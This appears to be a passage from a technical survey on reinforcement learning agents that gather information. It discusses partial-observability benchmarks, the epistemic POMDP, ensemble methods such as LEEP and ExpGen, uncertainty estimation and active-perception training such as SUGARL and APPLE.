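Ordinary training settings can also hide a real gap between agents with and without memory. Morad and colleagues found that memory barely helped on their version of *Battleship*, while Tao and colleagues found that it did help on theirs. Tao and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in tuning and testing. A benchmark builder who finds no gap should therefore tune both agents before concluding that memory doesn't help on the task.

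Even a clear gap doesn't show that a task rewards looking. The velocity-only Walker task is memory improvable, though the agent receives every useful reading without asking for it. RockSample, an older planning problem that is also in POBAX, does reward looking. A rover crosses a grid of rocks, earning 10 for sampling a good rock and losing 10 for sampling a bad one. It can also check a rock from a distance $d$, and the reading is correct with probability

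$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 2^{-d/d_{\max}}\right)$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance possible on the grid. A check is certain at the rock itself and 75 percent reliable from the far side of the grid.

If good and bad rocks are equally common, sampling without checking earns 0 on average. A rover that checks from the greatest distance and samples only when the reading is good averages $0.5 \times (0.75 \times 10 - 0.25 \times 10) = 2.5$ per rock. If it checks at the rock itself, it averages $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Ignoring travel time, moving closer doubles the value of the check, just as moving closer to the speaker helps in Amodei and colleagues' example.

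In RockSample, the better-informed agent in the POBAX comparison sees the latest reading from each rock it has checked or sampled. The gap therefore measures the value of remembering checks, but not the value of making them. To measure the value of making them, a builder can replace the results of the checks with random ones, retrain the agent and see how far its return falls. A small fall could mean that checking is worthless, or that the original agent never learned to check. A short hand-written policy that checks each rock before sampling it helps to separate the two. If it beats the best policy that never checks, the task rewards looking, even if the trained agents don't check.

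### A cue to remember and a cue to fetch

The difference between remembering and looking is clearest in the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with a reward on one side. A cue indicates which side. Ni and colleagues built two versions. In the passive version, the agent starts at the cue and only has to remember it until the junction. In the active version, the cue is behind the starting point, so the agent has to step back to read it before going to the junction.

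Two lengths describe the two mazes. The memory length is how far back the best policy has to remember, which is the whole episode in both mazes. The credit assignment length is the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned more than any worse one. In the passive maze it is 1, because the best action always brings more reward immediately. In the active maze it is the whole episode, because stepping back to read the cue brings no benefit until the agent reaches the junction.

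Ni and colleagues found that transformers, networks that process a long window of past inputs together, could remember a cue for 1,500 steps but did not improve long-term credit assignment. So an excellent score on the passive maze is no evidence that the same agent would learn to fetch the cue in the active one.

A long credit assignment length doesn't prove that a benchmark rewards looking either. In one variant of MuJoCo, the agent receives all its reward at the end of the episode, so the credit assignment length is the whole episode. But the current observation still contains everything the agent needs to choose an action, so it gains nothing by looking for more information.

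Many newer memory tasks resemble the passive maze. In *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025) compared 24 other robotics frameworks and marked only five as having manipulation tasks that need memory. They object that masking parts of a state doesn't capture what makes real robot tasks hard. Their own suite, MIKASA-Robo, has 32 tabletop tasks. In one, the robot sees a ball before a cup covers it, then has to touch the right cup. In another, it sees a coloured cube and later has to pick out the same colour. Most of the tasks show the robot the fact it needs and test whether it can use that fact later. The cup task would test looking if the robot arrived after the ball was covered and could lift a cup to check.

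In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks mostly test whether agents can retain information, and seldom whether they can replace it when it goes out of date. Their Endless T-Maze joins many corridors and gives the agent a new cue at the start of each one. An agent that still follows the old cue turns the wrong way. The maze therefore tests an additional skill that agents need in a changing world, but the agent still receives every cue without having to seek it.

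### How discounting changes the answer

Even when a cue is there to fetch, the trip has to be worth making. Suppose fetching it takes 20 extra steps and raises the chance of choosing the right side from 50 to 100 percent. The right side pays 1 and the wrong side pays 0. Every agent has to walk the main corridor, so its length reduces all returns by the same factor and drops out of the comparison. The detour pays if

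$$\gamma^{20} \times 1 > 0.5$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the left side is 0.82 and the agent should fetch the cue. With 0.95, it is 0.36 and the agent does better by guessing. The two sides are equal at a discount factor of about 0.966. More generally, if the agent succeeds with probability $p$ without the cue and $q$ with it, the detour is worthwhile if it takes fewer than $\ln(p/q)/\ln\gamma$ steps. The table gives the longest worthwhile detour when the cue makes success certain.

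| Chance of success without the cue | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 109 steps | 21 steps |
| One in two | 68 steps | 13 steps |
| Four in five | 22 steps | 4 steps |

This can make a benchmark result misleading, because the discount factor is often a training setting, while the published score may be a plain success rate that ignores how long the agent took. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.95 on the 20-step detour would learn to guess and score 50 percent. A reader might conclude that the agent was unable to look, when it had learned the best policy for its training objective. A builder can check for this before blaming the algorithm by recalculating the value of the detour with the discount factor used in training.

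A task designer can also reward looking by increasing the penalty for a wrong choice, without changing the discount factor. If the wrong side gives a reward of −1 instead of 0, guessing yields an average reward of zero, so fetching the cue is better than guessing at any discount factor above zero, provided the agent still has time to reach the junction.

In the POBAX mazes, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the discount factor is 0.99 and an episode in the smallest maze can last 2,000 steps. An agent that spends 50 steps working out where it is loses 39 percent of the discounted reward it would otherwise have collected, so this helps only if it shortens the rest of the trip by more than 50 steps. If the goal takes 500 steps to reach, the discounted reward is less than 0.01, which leaves the agent very little signal to learn from.

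### Suites built around sensing

In some newer benchmark suites, gathering information is the whole task. *Tactile MNIST* (Schneider, Duret and colleagues, 2025) introduces two such suites. Active Perception Gym, or ap_gym, has 11 fairly simple environments. The Tactile MNIST Benchmark Suite adds eight in which the agent explores by touch alone, using a simulation of a real fingertip-like sensor.

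In the best-known task, the agent gets 16 touches to identify a raised model of a handwritten digit that it can't see. One touch is rarely enough, because a short piece of a curve could belong to several digits. The agent has to find the digit, follow its outline and combine what it has felt.

At each step the agent chooses both a movement and a prediction. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{base}} - \ell(y^*, y)$$

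where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $y$ is the agent's prediction, $\ell$ is a measure of the error and $R_{\text{base}}$ covers anything else the designer wants to reward or penalise, such as large movements. A prediction never changes the hidden state. Since every prediction counts, an agent earns more by finding informative places early.

Schneider and colleagues ask researchers to report both the average accuracy over an episode and the accuracy at the last step. The last-step accuracy shows whether an agent found enough information, while the average also depends on how fast it did so. For example, suppose two agents each get 16 touches to identify one of ten digits, and each guesses at random until it recognises the digit, then always answers correctly. If one recognises it at the fourth touch and the other at the twelfth, both finish at 100 percent, but their average accuracies are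 83 and 38 percent.

Each agent's score is its prediction error divided by the error of an agent that guesses blindly, which allows comparison across tasks. A score of 1 means that sensing brought no benefit, and 0 means perfect prediction. A second baseline moves at random but learns to predict from whatever it happens to feel or see. Comparing an agent with this baseline shows whether choosing where to look helped, which a comparison with blind guessing can't show.

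By this measure, the suite ranges from easy to unsolved. Trained agents solve or nearly solve some of the introductory tasks, including LightDark, where the agent can read its position accurately only near a light. In Starstruck, where the agent has to count one to three stars among other objects, no method clearly beats random movement, and final accuracies are 35 and 37 percent, hardly better than a one-in-three guess. The choice of touches may still matter in Starstruck, because these agents learned too little about the answer for their results to show how much good touches would help. A hand-written sweep across the platform, with a well-trained predictor, would be a better check.

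The design also makes looking easier to learn than it is in the active T-maze, because a useful touch can improve the very next prediction and so earn a reward almost immediately. In the digit task, the agent can only explore, so it has to decide where to touch but never whether touching is worthwhile. The household robot has to decide both. A builder could use ap_gym to develop an agent's ability to choose where to look, but would need another task, with a real alternative to looking, to test whether the agent can judge when looking is worthwhile.

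### Why simple benchmarks are still useful

Tasks without hidden information became popular for good reasons. Luo and colleagues describe shared environments as the control variables of reinforcement learning research. When everyone uses the same observations, rules and rewards, researchers can tell how much a new algorithm contributed, and others can check the result. Stacking four Atari frames removes the complication of hidden information so that researchers can study how an agent learns to act from pixels. Atari is still useful for testing control, even though this choice makes it a poor test of looking.

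Speed is another reason. Morad and colleagues note that training a single policy on popular benchmarks with 3D graphics can take hundreds of billions of steps and several weeks. Many of the networks in their suite finish learning in under two hours on a consumer graphics card, which let them run more than 1,700 trials. When results are as sensitive to tuning as those on *Battleship*, a researcher who can do only one or two runs can't tell whether a method is weak or badly tuned.

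A small task can also isolate one skill. If an agent succeeds in the passive T-maze and fails in the active one, its memory works and its problem is learning to fetch the cue. The same failure in a photorealistic house could come from vision, walking, memory or the reward.

Small tasks, however, are easy to solve by habit. In the active T-maze, stepping back is the right opening move in every episode, so an agent can learn it without representing any uncertainty. Adding episodes in which the answer is visible from the start, and penalizing the unnecessary trip, would force the agent to look only when it needs to.

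### How well the 2016 guess holds up

Amodei and colleagues rightly suspected that the environments most people were using were not rich enough to require looking. Atari with stacked frames and MuJoCo with the full state give an agent almost nothing to look for. In 2023, Morad and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of benchmarks were still designed around fully observed problems. They had a reason to stress the gap because they were introducing a rival suite, but the rules of the older tasks support their claim.

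"Rich" is a slightly misleading word for what was missing, though, because extra visual detail would not have made Atari games reward looking. *Montezuma's Revenge* has many rooms and detailed graphics but hides very little. The tiger problem has only two doors, yet it rewards looking several times in a row, and RockSample (2004) rewards looking on a plain grid.

The evidence that environments explain the behaviour is weaker. Ordinary methods learn to look on LightDark and some of the other simple ap_gym tasks, but they often fail elsewhere in the two suites. Schneider and colleagues report that all their baselines needed millions of interactions to learn a workable way of exploring. Some of the failures come from difficult perception, since recognising one of 200 kinds of object from small glimpses would be hard even for an agent that always chose the best place to look. Perception isn't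 difficult in the active T-maze, but the delayed reward creates a credit assignment problem that better memory doesn't solve. So the choice of environments probably explains a good part of the behaviour reported in 2016, and the training methods explain some of the rest.

These suites also mostly don't test agents on inputs unlike those in training. Amodei and colleagues proposed an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond sensibly to its own estimate of its transcription errors. None of these suites contains such a task. In RockSample, for example, the rover's sensor behaves the same way in training and testing, so the rover can learn exactly how reliable it is at each distance. The closest case is a small trial by Schneider and colleagues, who took policies trained in simulation and tested them on recorded touches of real 3D-printed digits.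 Final accuracy fell from 78 to 66 percent.

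## Representing what the agent does not know

The three questions in the previous section apply to the training task. After deployment, an agent may also need to gather information because it may not be able to interpret everything it sees, and no check of the training task will reveal this need.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robotic zookeeper that trains in a limited number of zoos and then has to find the otter enclosure in a new one. It can peek through the windows until it sees otters, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo. It can also follow a hand-drawn map that always shows where the otters are, but it has to learn to read the map.

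After enough training, the robot reads every training map correctly. In the training zoos, relying on the map then always succeeds, while peeking succeeds 95 percent of the time, so an algorithm that maximises reward teaches the robot to rely on the map. If the robot reads only 80 percent of new maps correctly, relying on the map succeeds 15 percentage points less often than peeking. As with the simulator in which every mug was empty, more exploration during training would not fix this.

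The task would fail the previous section's first question because the map contains every relevant fact. The robot is uncertain about what the map means, and this uncertainty is epistemic because more maps would reduce it.

The robot can do better than either strategy if it can estimate which maps it will read correctly. Suppose half the new maps resemble the training maps and the robot reads all of those correctly, but it reads only 60 percent of the others correctly, which gives the same 80 percent overall. If it used the familiar maps and peeked in the other zoos, it would succeed in $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 95 = 97.5$ percent of all the new zoos. If it were equally confident about both kinds of map, it would never peek and would succeed in only 80 percent.

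### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as a POMDP in which the hidden fact is the environment itself. They build it in four steps:

1. The designer chooses a prior, which gives a probability to each environment the agent might face. For the zookeeper, each candidate environment includes a complete rule for what every possible map means.
2. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn the prior into a posterior, $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$. Rules that misread a training map drop out, but many remain that agree on the training maps and disagree on new ones.
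3. Each episode begins by drawing one environment $\mathcal{M}$ from the posterior, which stays fixed until the episode ends.
4. The agent sees the ordinary state $s$, such as the map and its own position, but not which environment the draw produced.

The full state is therefore the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, and the agent observes only $s$. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP. Peeking has value in this POMDP because the otters could be in different enclosures on the same map, depending on which environment the agent is in.

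Their central proposition links a policy's expected return in this problem to its expected return at test time:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\big]$$

The left side is the return of policy $\pi$ in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return in the true environment, given the training data. So the best policy for the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected return at test time. This assumes that the true environment is drawn from the designer's prior. If the prior rules out maps with south at the top, no amount of training data will give them any probability, and the proposition doesn't apply to a zoo that uses one.

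The proof is short because the equation follows almost directly from the definition of the epistemic POMDP. The equation means that the earlier results about POMDPs also apply to generalisation. For example, the best policy usually needs memory, since whatever happens during an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. The best action may also not be optimal in any of the candidate environments. Peeking, such as raising the camera over the mug, is an action of this kind, so a builder can't get an agent to peek by finding the best policy for each candidate and choosing among them.

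Later researchers have applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The data cover only some situations, so many candidate environments fit them equally well. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats this as an epistemic POMDP and has the agent plan at test time with a learned model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also builds on the epistemic POMDP and explains how it differs from meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent faces many actual tasks and the designer specifies how often each occurs. The epistemic POMDP has one true environment, and the other candidates exist only because the agent lacks knowledge, so meta-learning methods need some modification to solve it.

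### Guessing the same wrong label

Ghosh and colleagues tested their argument on a guessing game built from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and names its category. A correct answer ends the game with a reward of 0. A wrong answer gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. Before training, they gave it a record of every possible guess for every training picture, so any failure could not be due to too little exploration. The agent still learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. If that answer is wrong for a new picture, the agent sees the same picture again and repeats the answer until the game ends.

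They compared the DQN agent with two variants. One guessed at random after a wrong first answer, and the other tried the categories in order from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but both variants did better on new pictures.

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose an agent's first guess is right for 90 percent of new pictures. If it repeats its wrong answers, it loses 20 points in a tenth of its games, or 2 points a game on average. An agent that rules out each wrong label can make at most nine mistakes before only the right one is left, so it loses at most 0.9 points a game on average. If the nine labels left after the first mistake are equally likely, it makes five mistakes on average in those games and loses 0.5 points a game overall. An agent that guesses at random after the first mistake loses about 0.88 points a game.

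An agent can rule out wrong labels only if it remembers its earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent with no memory should guess at random, choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being right. With two possible labels at 90 and 10 percent, it should pick the likelier one 75 percent of the time. If it can keep guessing until it is right, it makes 0.6 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 for an agent that remembers its first guess. The randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty. Many algorithms reward random behaviour everywhere, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems a policy that is random everywhere does hardly better than one that ignores its input.

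*Beyond Markovian* (2025) proves a related result for language-model reasoning. Its example is a tree with several answers at the bottom, each equally likely to be right. With four answers, a policy that cannot adapt to its failures succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that can adapt always reaches the right answer. Each added level doubles the number of answers, so the advantage of adapting grows exponentially with depth.

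In both cases the agent finds out immediately that it was wrong and loses little by trying again. The household robot finds out only after it has spilled the coffee, so it would do better to look before its first guess than to learn from its mistakes.

### LEEP and its results

Computing the exact posterior is impractical when an agent sees its environment as images. Ghosh and colleagues therefore approximate it with an ensemble of separately trained networks, using an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP randomly samples several sets of training levels with replacement, so each set repeats some levels and omits others. It then trains one policy on each set with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm.

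Each member policy loses reward when its action probabilities differ from those of a combined policy, which LEEP also deploys. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescales these values to sum to 1. If three members choose "left" with 98 percent probability and the fourth chooses "right" with 98 percent, the combined policy picks each half the time. An average would pick "left" 74 percent of the time, but averaging did worse in the paper's maze tests.

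The proof behind LEEP requires a penalty coefficient in the thousands when the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards go up to 1. The experiments used a coefficient of 1, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't cover the version tested.

They tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels from its full range. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives the average test scores after 25 million training steps, including those of a PPO agent with a recurrent network.

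| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

Solving a maze earns 10 points, so LEEP solved about 65 percent of new mazes and PPO about 51 percent. LEEP's gain is smaller in Heist, and in BigFish it is well within the variation between PPO runs. Ghosh and colleagues count Dodgeball as a clear improvement, but these figures show almost no improvement. LEEP without its penalty scored 5.78 in Maze, so the ensemble alone accounts for about half the improvement there.

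Memory alone hardly helped. The recurrent network could identify the training level with more than 99 percent accuracy, but this added no information beyond what was already on the screen. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, found a more striking example when they hid the walls and the goal of each maze. A policy with memory solved 85 percent of its 128 training mazes, which it could do only by working out from its own movements which maze it was in. In new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. It had learned to gather information only for telling the training mazes apart.

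Zisselman and colleagues also ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games. It beat PPO on three of them (Maze, Heist and BigFish) and scored lower on the other 13. In StarPilot it scored 3.2 to PPO's 24.9, and it did nearly as badly on its training levels, so it had failed to learn the game, possibly because LEEP divides a fixed amount of experience among its policies. Zisselman and colleagues were introducing a rival method, but they used LEEP's original code and consulted its developers about the settings.

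LEEP would not necessarily teach the zookeeper to peek, either. A robot that has learned all the training maps makes no mistakes on any set drawn from them, so following the map still scores higher than peeking in LEEP's approximation. If the members read a new map differently, the combined policy mostly chooses at random among the enclosures they suggest.

Zisselman and colleagues replace this random choice with deliberate exploration. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten policies to earn the game's reward and a separate policy to visit as many different states as it can. When enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps, so that the agent may reach a state where enough of them agree again. ExpGen solved 74 percent of new Heist levels and 83 percent of new mazes, compared with 66 percent of new mazes for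 LEEP.

It works because exploring carries over to new levels better than seeking reward does. In Maze, with 200 training levels, the exploration policy's score fell by 1.7 percent on new levels, while the score of a policy trained for reward fell by 38.8 percent. An agent can memorise the route to a particular goal, but to visit everything it has to learn a more general habit. The zookeeper's peeking carries over for the same reason.

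Exploring everywhere is a crude way to reduce uncertainty, though. ExpGen scored below plain PPO on two games, Plunder and Leaper. A household robot that roamed the kitchen whenever its networks disagreed would seldom look into the mug. Zisselman and colleagues also warn that agents should limit exploration at test time where a wrong action could be disastrous.

### Estimating uncertainty

LEEP and ExpGen both treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. For the mug, this would miss the most common reason to look. Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that a mug is full, and the robot averages their estimates. The entropy of the average, or total uncertainty, has two parts:

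$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} H(p_i) + \text{disagreement}$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the second is whatever remains.

| Each network's probability that the mug is full | Total uncertainty | Due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.08 bits | 0 |

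Networks trained on many side views would give the top row for an ordinary mug. Their predictions are similarly uncertain because the view doesn't show whether the mug is empty, so a robot that looked again only when the networks disagreed would not raise its camera. The middle row suggests an unfamiliar kind of mug. The bottom row could mean that the mug is plainly empty, or that it is unfamiliar and all four networks are making the same mistake, and the numbers alone can't distinguish these cases.

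Ensembles are most likely to make this shared mistake when their members have learned the same misleading cue. If every empty mug in the training data was white, all four networks may classify a white mug as empty. Resampling the data would not help, because every sample would contain the same pattern. Adding members can still improve results. In Rahme's tests on Maze, one, two, four and eight policies scored 5.11, 5.85, 6.53 and 6.91, though the larger ensembles also used more training in total.

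An ensemble can also improve an agent's performance without making it gather more information. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train several new networks to imitate a fully trained agent. They find that the ensemble can perform significantly better than the original agent in new environments, especially if it learns from varied data. A builder who sees such an improvement still has to check whether the agent has learned to recognise when it is uncertain.

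Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation to Bayesian inference that takes less computation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. The Monte Carlo version keeps dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network several times and measures how much the outputs vary. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) uses it to detect uncertainty in a policy's next action. The method deliberately leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, so a mug robot built this way could ignore the uncertainty in the top row. All the runs also come from one trained network, so they can all rely on the same misleading cue, as the members of an ensemble can.

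A learned belief instead updates during the episode. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes VariBAD, a method in which a network turns the agent's recent experience into a probability distribution over the hidden features of its task. Each new transition and reward changes the distribution, and the policy takes it into account when choosing an action. This suits information gathering because the agent can learn how looking will change its belief. It also avoids exact Bayesian planning, which *EUBRL* (2025) calls typically intractable.

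A network that has learned to recognise certain tasks may treat an unfamiliar one as the closest task it knows. If the robot has trained only with light plastic mugs, it may lift an empty stoneware mug and become almost certain that it is full. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) infers a belief about hidden features, such as friction or wind direction, from a short history. Its theoretical analysis assumes that the agent's initial states and actions in the new environment fall within the range of the training data, so it doesn't cover the agents that most need to recognise their own ignorance.

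None of these methods guarantees a warning on unfamiliar input, so a builder has to check the estimate against real mistakes. For the zookeeper, the builder would train the map reader on some zoos, freeze it, and record how often it is right in the others at each confidence level. The robot should peek whenever the reader's success rate at its current confidence level is below 95 percent. The robot could also learn this rule from reward in those other zoos, because peeking earns more there whenever the reader is unreliable. But a rule learned this way holds only if later zoos resemble the ones it was learned in.

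### Doubt about the state and the rules together

*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) considers an agent that is unsure of both its present state and how its world works. In the paper's example, a robot with a loose wheel drifts off course. It can't tell whether it has misjudged its position or its wheel is faulty, because answering either question requires the answer to the other.

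One study tested a simulated two-legged walker that had trained with a recurrent network under normal conditions. In one severe case, hiding some sensors reduced its performance by 19 percent and changing its dynamics reduced it by 27 percent. Together, the two problems reduced performance by 77 percent, much more than the 46 percent sum of the separate losses. Across 120 configurations, however, the combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5 percent of normal performance in only about 13 percent of cases. This happened in about 23 percent of configurations where the walker's actions took effect late, compared with 9 percent of those without a delay.

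Banerjee and Goan want the agent to detect this condition as it happens. Ideally, they would measure the mutual information between the state and the dynamics, which is how much learning one would reveal about the other. Since this is intractable, they add two scores, one for each kind of uncertainty. The sum is an upper limit on the mutual information, but it can be large even when the two uncertainties are unrelated.

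The score for the dynamics comes from five small networks that learn to predict normal movement and then stay fixed. It rises when their prediction errors exceed the normal level, so it responds to surprises that have already happened. The score for the state comes from a formula based on the fraction of sensors the experimenters hid and the length of the delay they imposed. A one-step delay adds 0.3, and they report an average total of 0.332 for the delayed walker. About nine tenths of that signal therefore comes from information that a robot with an undetected fault would not have.

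In a representative run with both problems, the signal spiked before the walker fell. Banerjee and Goan propose that the agent run diagnostic movements when the signal is high, but they have not tested such a policy. The five networks are also fixed, so they couldn't learn from these movements. Banerjee and Goan suggest keeping them as a reference and adding a second ensemble that continues to learn from each test.

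## Training an agent to take clarifying observations

An agent that can tell when it is uncertain still has to learn what to do about it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026) summarise active perception as the view that a robot should sense with a purpose, and trace it to work on "active vision" in 1987 and Ruzena Bajcsy's 1988 paper *Active Perception*. The hardware and computers of the time limited early robots with movable cameras. Later planners mostly chose each new viewpoint by how much it would add to a map, and less by what a robot heading for a particular goal needed to see.

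*APPLE* (Schneider, de Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that most methods for touch were also built for a single task, such as working out an object's shape, and often picked each touch for what it would reveal immediately. Reinforcement learning is more general because, given a goal, the agent can learn which observations it needs. The builder still has to decide how the agent can sense, what reward will teach it to use those senses, and what extra help it gets during training.

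### The sensing action

Most sensing actions move a camera, and the agent usually has other things to do at the same time. Shang and Ryoo tested whether one policy should control both the camera and the agent's other actions in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (2023). In 26 Atari games, their agent saw only a square window of a screen 84 pixels wide. The window was 20, 30 or 50 pixels wide, and the agent could place it in 16 positions as it played.

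A single policy has to choose a move and a window position together, so a game with six moves has 96 combinations. Their method, SUGARL, has a motor policy that plays the game and a sensory policy that places the window, so it compares only 22 options. It learns a value for each choice and trains on the sum:

$$Q = Q_{\text{motor}} + Q_{\text{sensory}}$$

Both policies therefore learn from the same reward. The sum can't represent a case where the best view depends on the agent's current move, but it makes learning much easier. On a scale where 1 is the score of an ordinary agent that saw the whole screen, SUGARL scored 0.805 with the largest window and the single policy scored 0.171. Part of this gap comes from an extra reward in SUGARL, but SUGARL still scored 0.421 without it.

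These scores come after a million steps of training. After five million, SUGARL's score had risen to 1.553, while the agent that saw the whole screen had reached 4.106, so choosing where to look only partly made up for the limited view.

A well-placed fixed camera can also outperform one moved by a learned policy. Shang and Ryoo tested SUGARL on five simulated robot tasks and compared it with four manually chosen camera positions. In the door-opening task, the best version of SUGARL scored 291 and the best manually chosen view scored 241. In the block-lifting task, a camera mounted on the robot's hand scored 234, and no version of SUGARL scored above 107. It therefore makes sense to try a few fixed cameras before training a policy to move one.

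Touching an object also takes time and can disturb it, as Schneider and colleagues note in presenting their touch benchmark. The agent may also have to pay for a measurement, for example when it sends a sample to a laboratory or asks a person to check something. Shang and Ryoo let their agent move its window at every step without penalty. They acknowledge that this would not suit a remotely controlled robot whose sensors are slow or expensive to adjust, and suggest adding a penalty for sensing and giving the agent a larger memory.

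A simple example shows why it needs both. Suppose the household robot is minding a pan of milk while it clears the table. In any minute there is a 2 percent chance that the milk starts to boil over. Each further minute before the robot notices costs 10, and going to look costs 1. If the robot looks every $n$ minutes, the milk boils unnoticed for $(n-1)/2$ minutes on average, so the cost per minute is roughly

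$$\frac{1}{n} + 0.02 \times 10 \times \frac{n-1}{2}$$

| The robot looks | Cost of looking, per minute | Cost of spilled milk, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Every 3 minutes | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Every 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Looking every three minutes is best, and looking every minute is as bad as looking every ten. To follow this rule, the robot has to remember when it last looked. If the designer had set the penalty for a look at 0.1 because looking seemed harmless, the robot would have learned to look every minute and would hardly have cleared the table. The penalty should reflect what a look uses up, such as time, battery charge or a person's attention. If the discount factor already penalises delay, the penalty for looking should not count the same time again.

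### The training signal

The task's own reward is the simplest training signal, and it is sometimes enough to teach an agent to take clarifying observations. Malczyk and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to fly through a corridor of obstacles to a goal within ten seconds. The policy controlled the aircraft's movement and, in some versions, where its camera pointed. Some versions also received a map of a cube of space about two metres wide around the aircraft, with each small cell marked as free, occupied or unknown. With 30 obstacles, the results were as follows:

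| Version | Reached the goal | Crashed | Share of the space seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 65.3% | 32.4% | 26.5% |
| Movable camera | 83.2% | 16.3% | 41.5% |
| Fixed camera and local map | 85.5% | 4.8% | 29.6% |
| Movable camera and local map | 95.4% | 2.6% | 43.4% |

None of these agents received a reward for gathering information. Those with a movable camera still learned to use it, and they crashed about half as often as agents with a fixed camera and the same inputs. The map reduced crashes even more, because it let the agent avoid obstacles that had left the camera's view.

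The agents learned to look because the reward included a penalty for every occupied or unknown cell within 40 centimetres of the aircraft. Flying into unseen space was therefore penalised as much as flying close to an obstacle, and an agent could avoid part of the penalty by looking first. A designer could penalise the household robot for tipping any mug it had not checked, but the robot would then check mugs that were plainly empty.

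#### Rewarding correct predictions

APPLE, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, uses the reward from the ap_gym tasks, which penalises errors in the prediction the agent makes at each step. Schneider and colleagues show that the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the network, splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) \sum_t \gamma^t \tilde{r}_t\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \ell_t\Big]$$

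Here $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ are the movements and observations in an episode, $\tilde{r}_t$ is the total reward at step $t$, and $\ell_t$ is the prediction error. The first part is reinforcement learning, which makes movements more likely if good predictions followed them. The second part is supervised learning, which improves the predictions the agent makes from what it has touched. The two parts can be separated because a prediction never changes the object.

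The agent's reward depends on a predictor that is still learning. Early in training, a touch on the tip of a "7" may not help the predictor identify the digit, though the same touch would be enough later. APPLE learns from stored experience, so it recalculates the reward for each old touch with the current predictor. Otherwise the agent would keep avoiding touches that seemed useless only because the predictor had not yet learned to use them.

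This signal is closely related to information gain. If the error is the logarithmic loss and the predictor's probabilities are correct, the expected error equals the remaining entropy of the answer. A touch then lowers the expected error by exactly the amount of information it provides about the answer. Unlike a general reward for information, this signal gives no reward for learning facts irrelevant to the answer, such as which side of a coin under a cup is facing up.

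Schneider and colleagues tested two versions of APPLE, built on the standard algorithms SAC and CrossQ, against an agent that moved at random but still learned to predict.

| Task | Random movement | APPLE with SAC | APPLE with CrossQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle or square, seen through a small window (final accuracy) | 68% | 97% | 96% |
| Digit, by touch (final accuracy) | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Volume of a digit, by touch (final error) | 1.07 cm³ | 0.99 cm³ | 1.05 cm³ |

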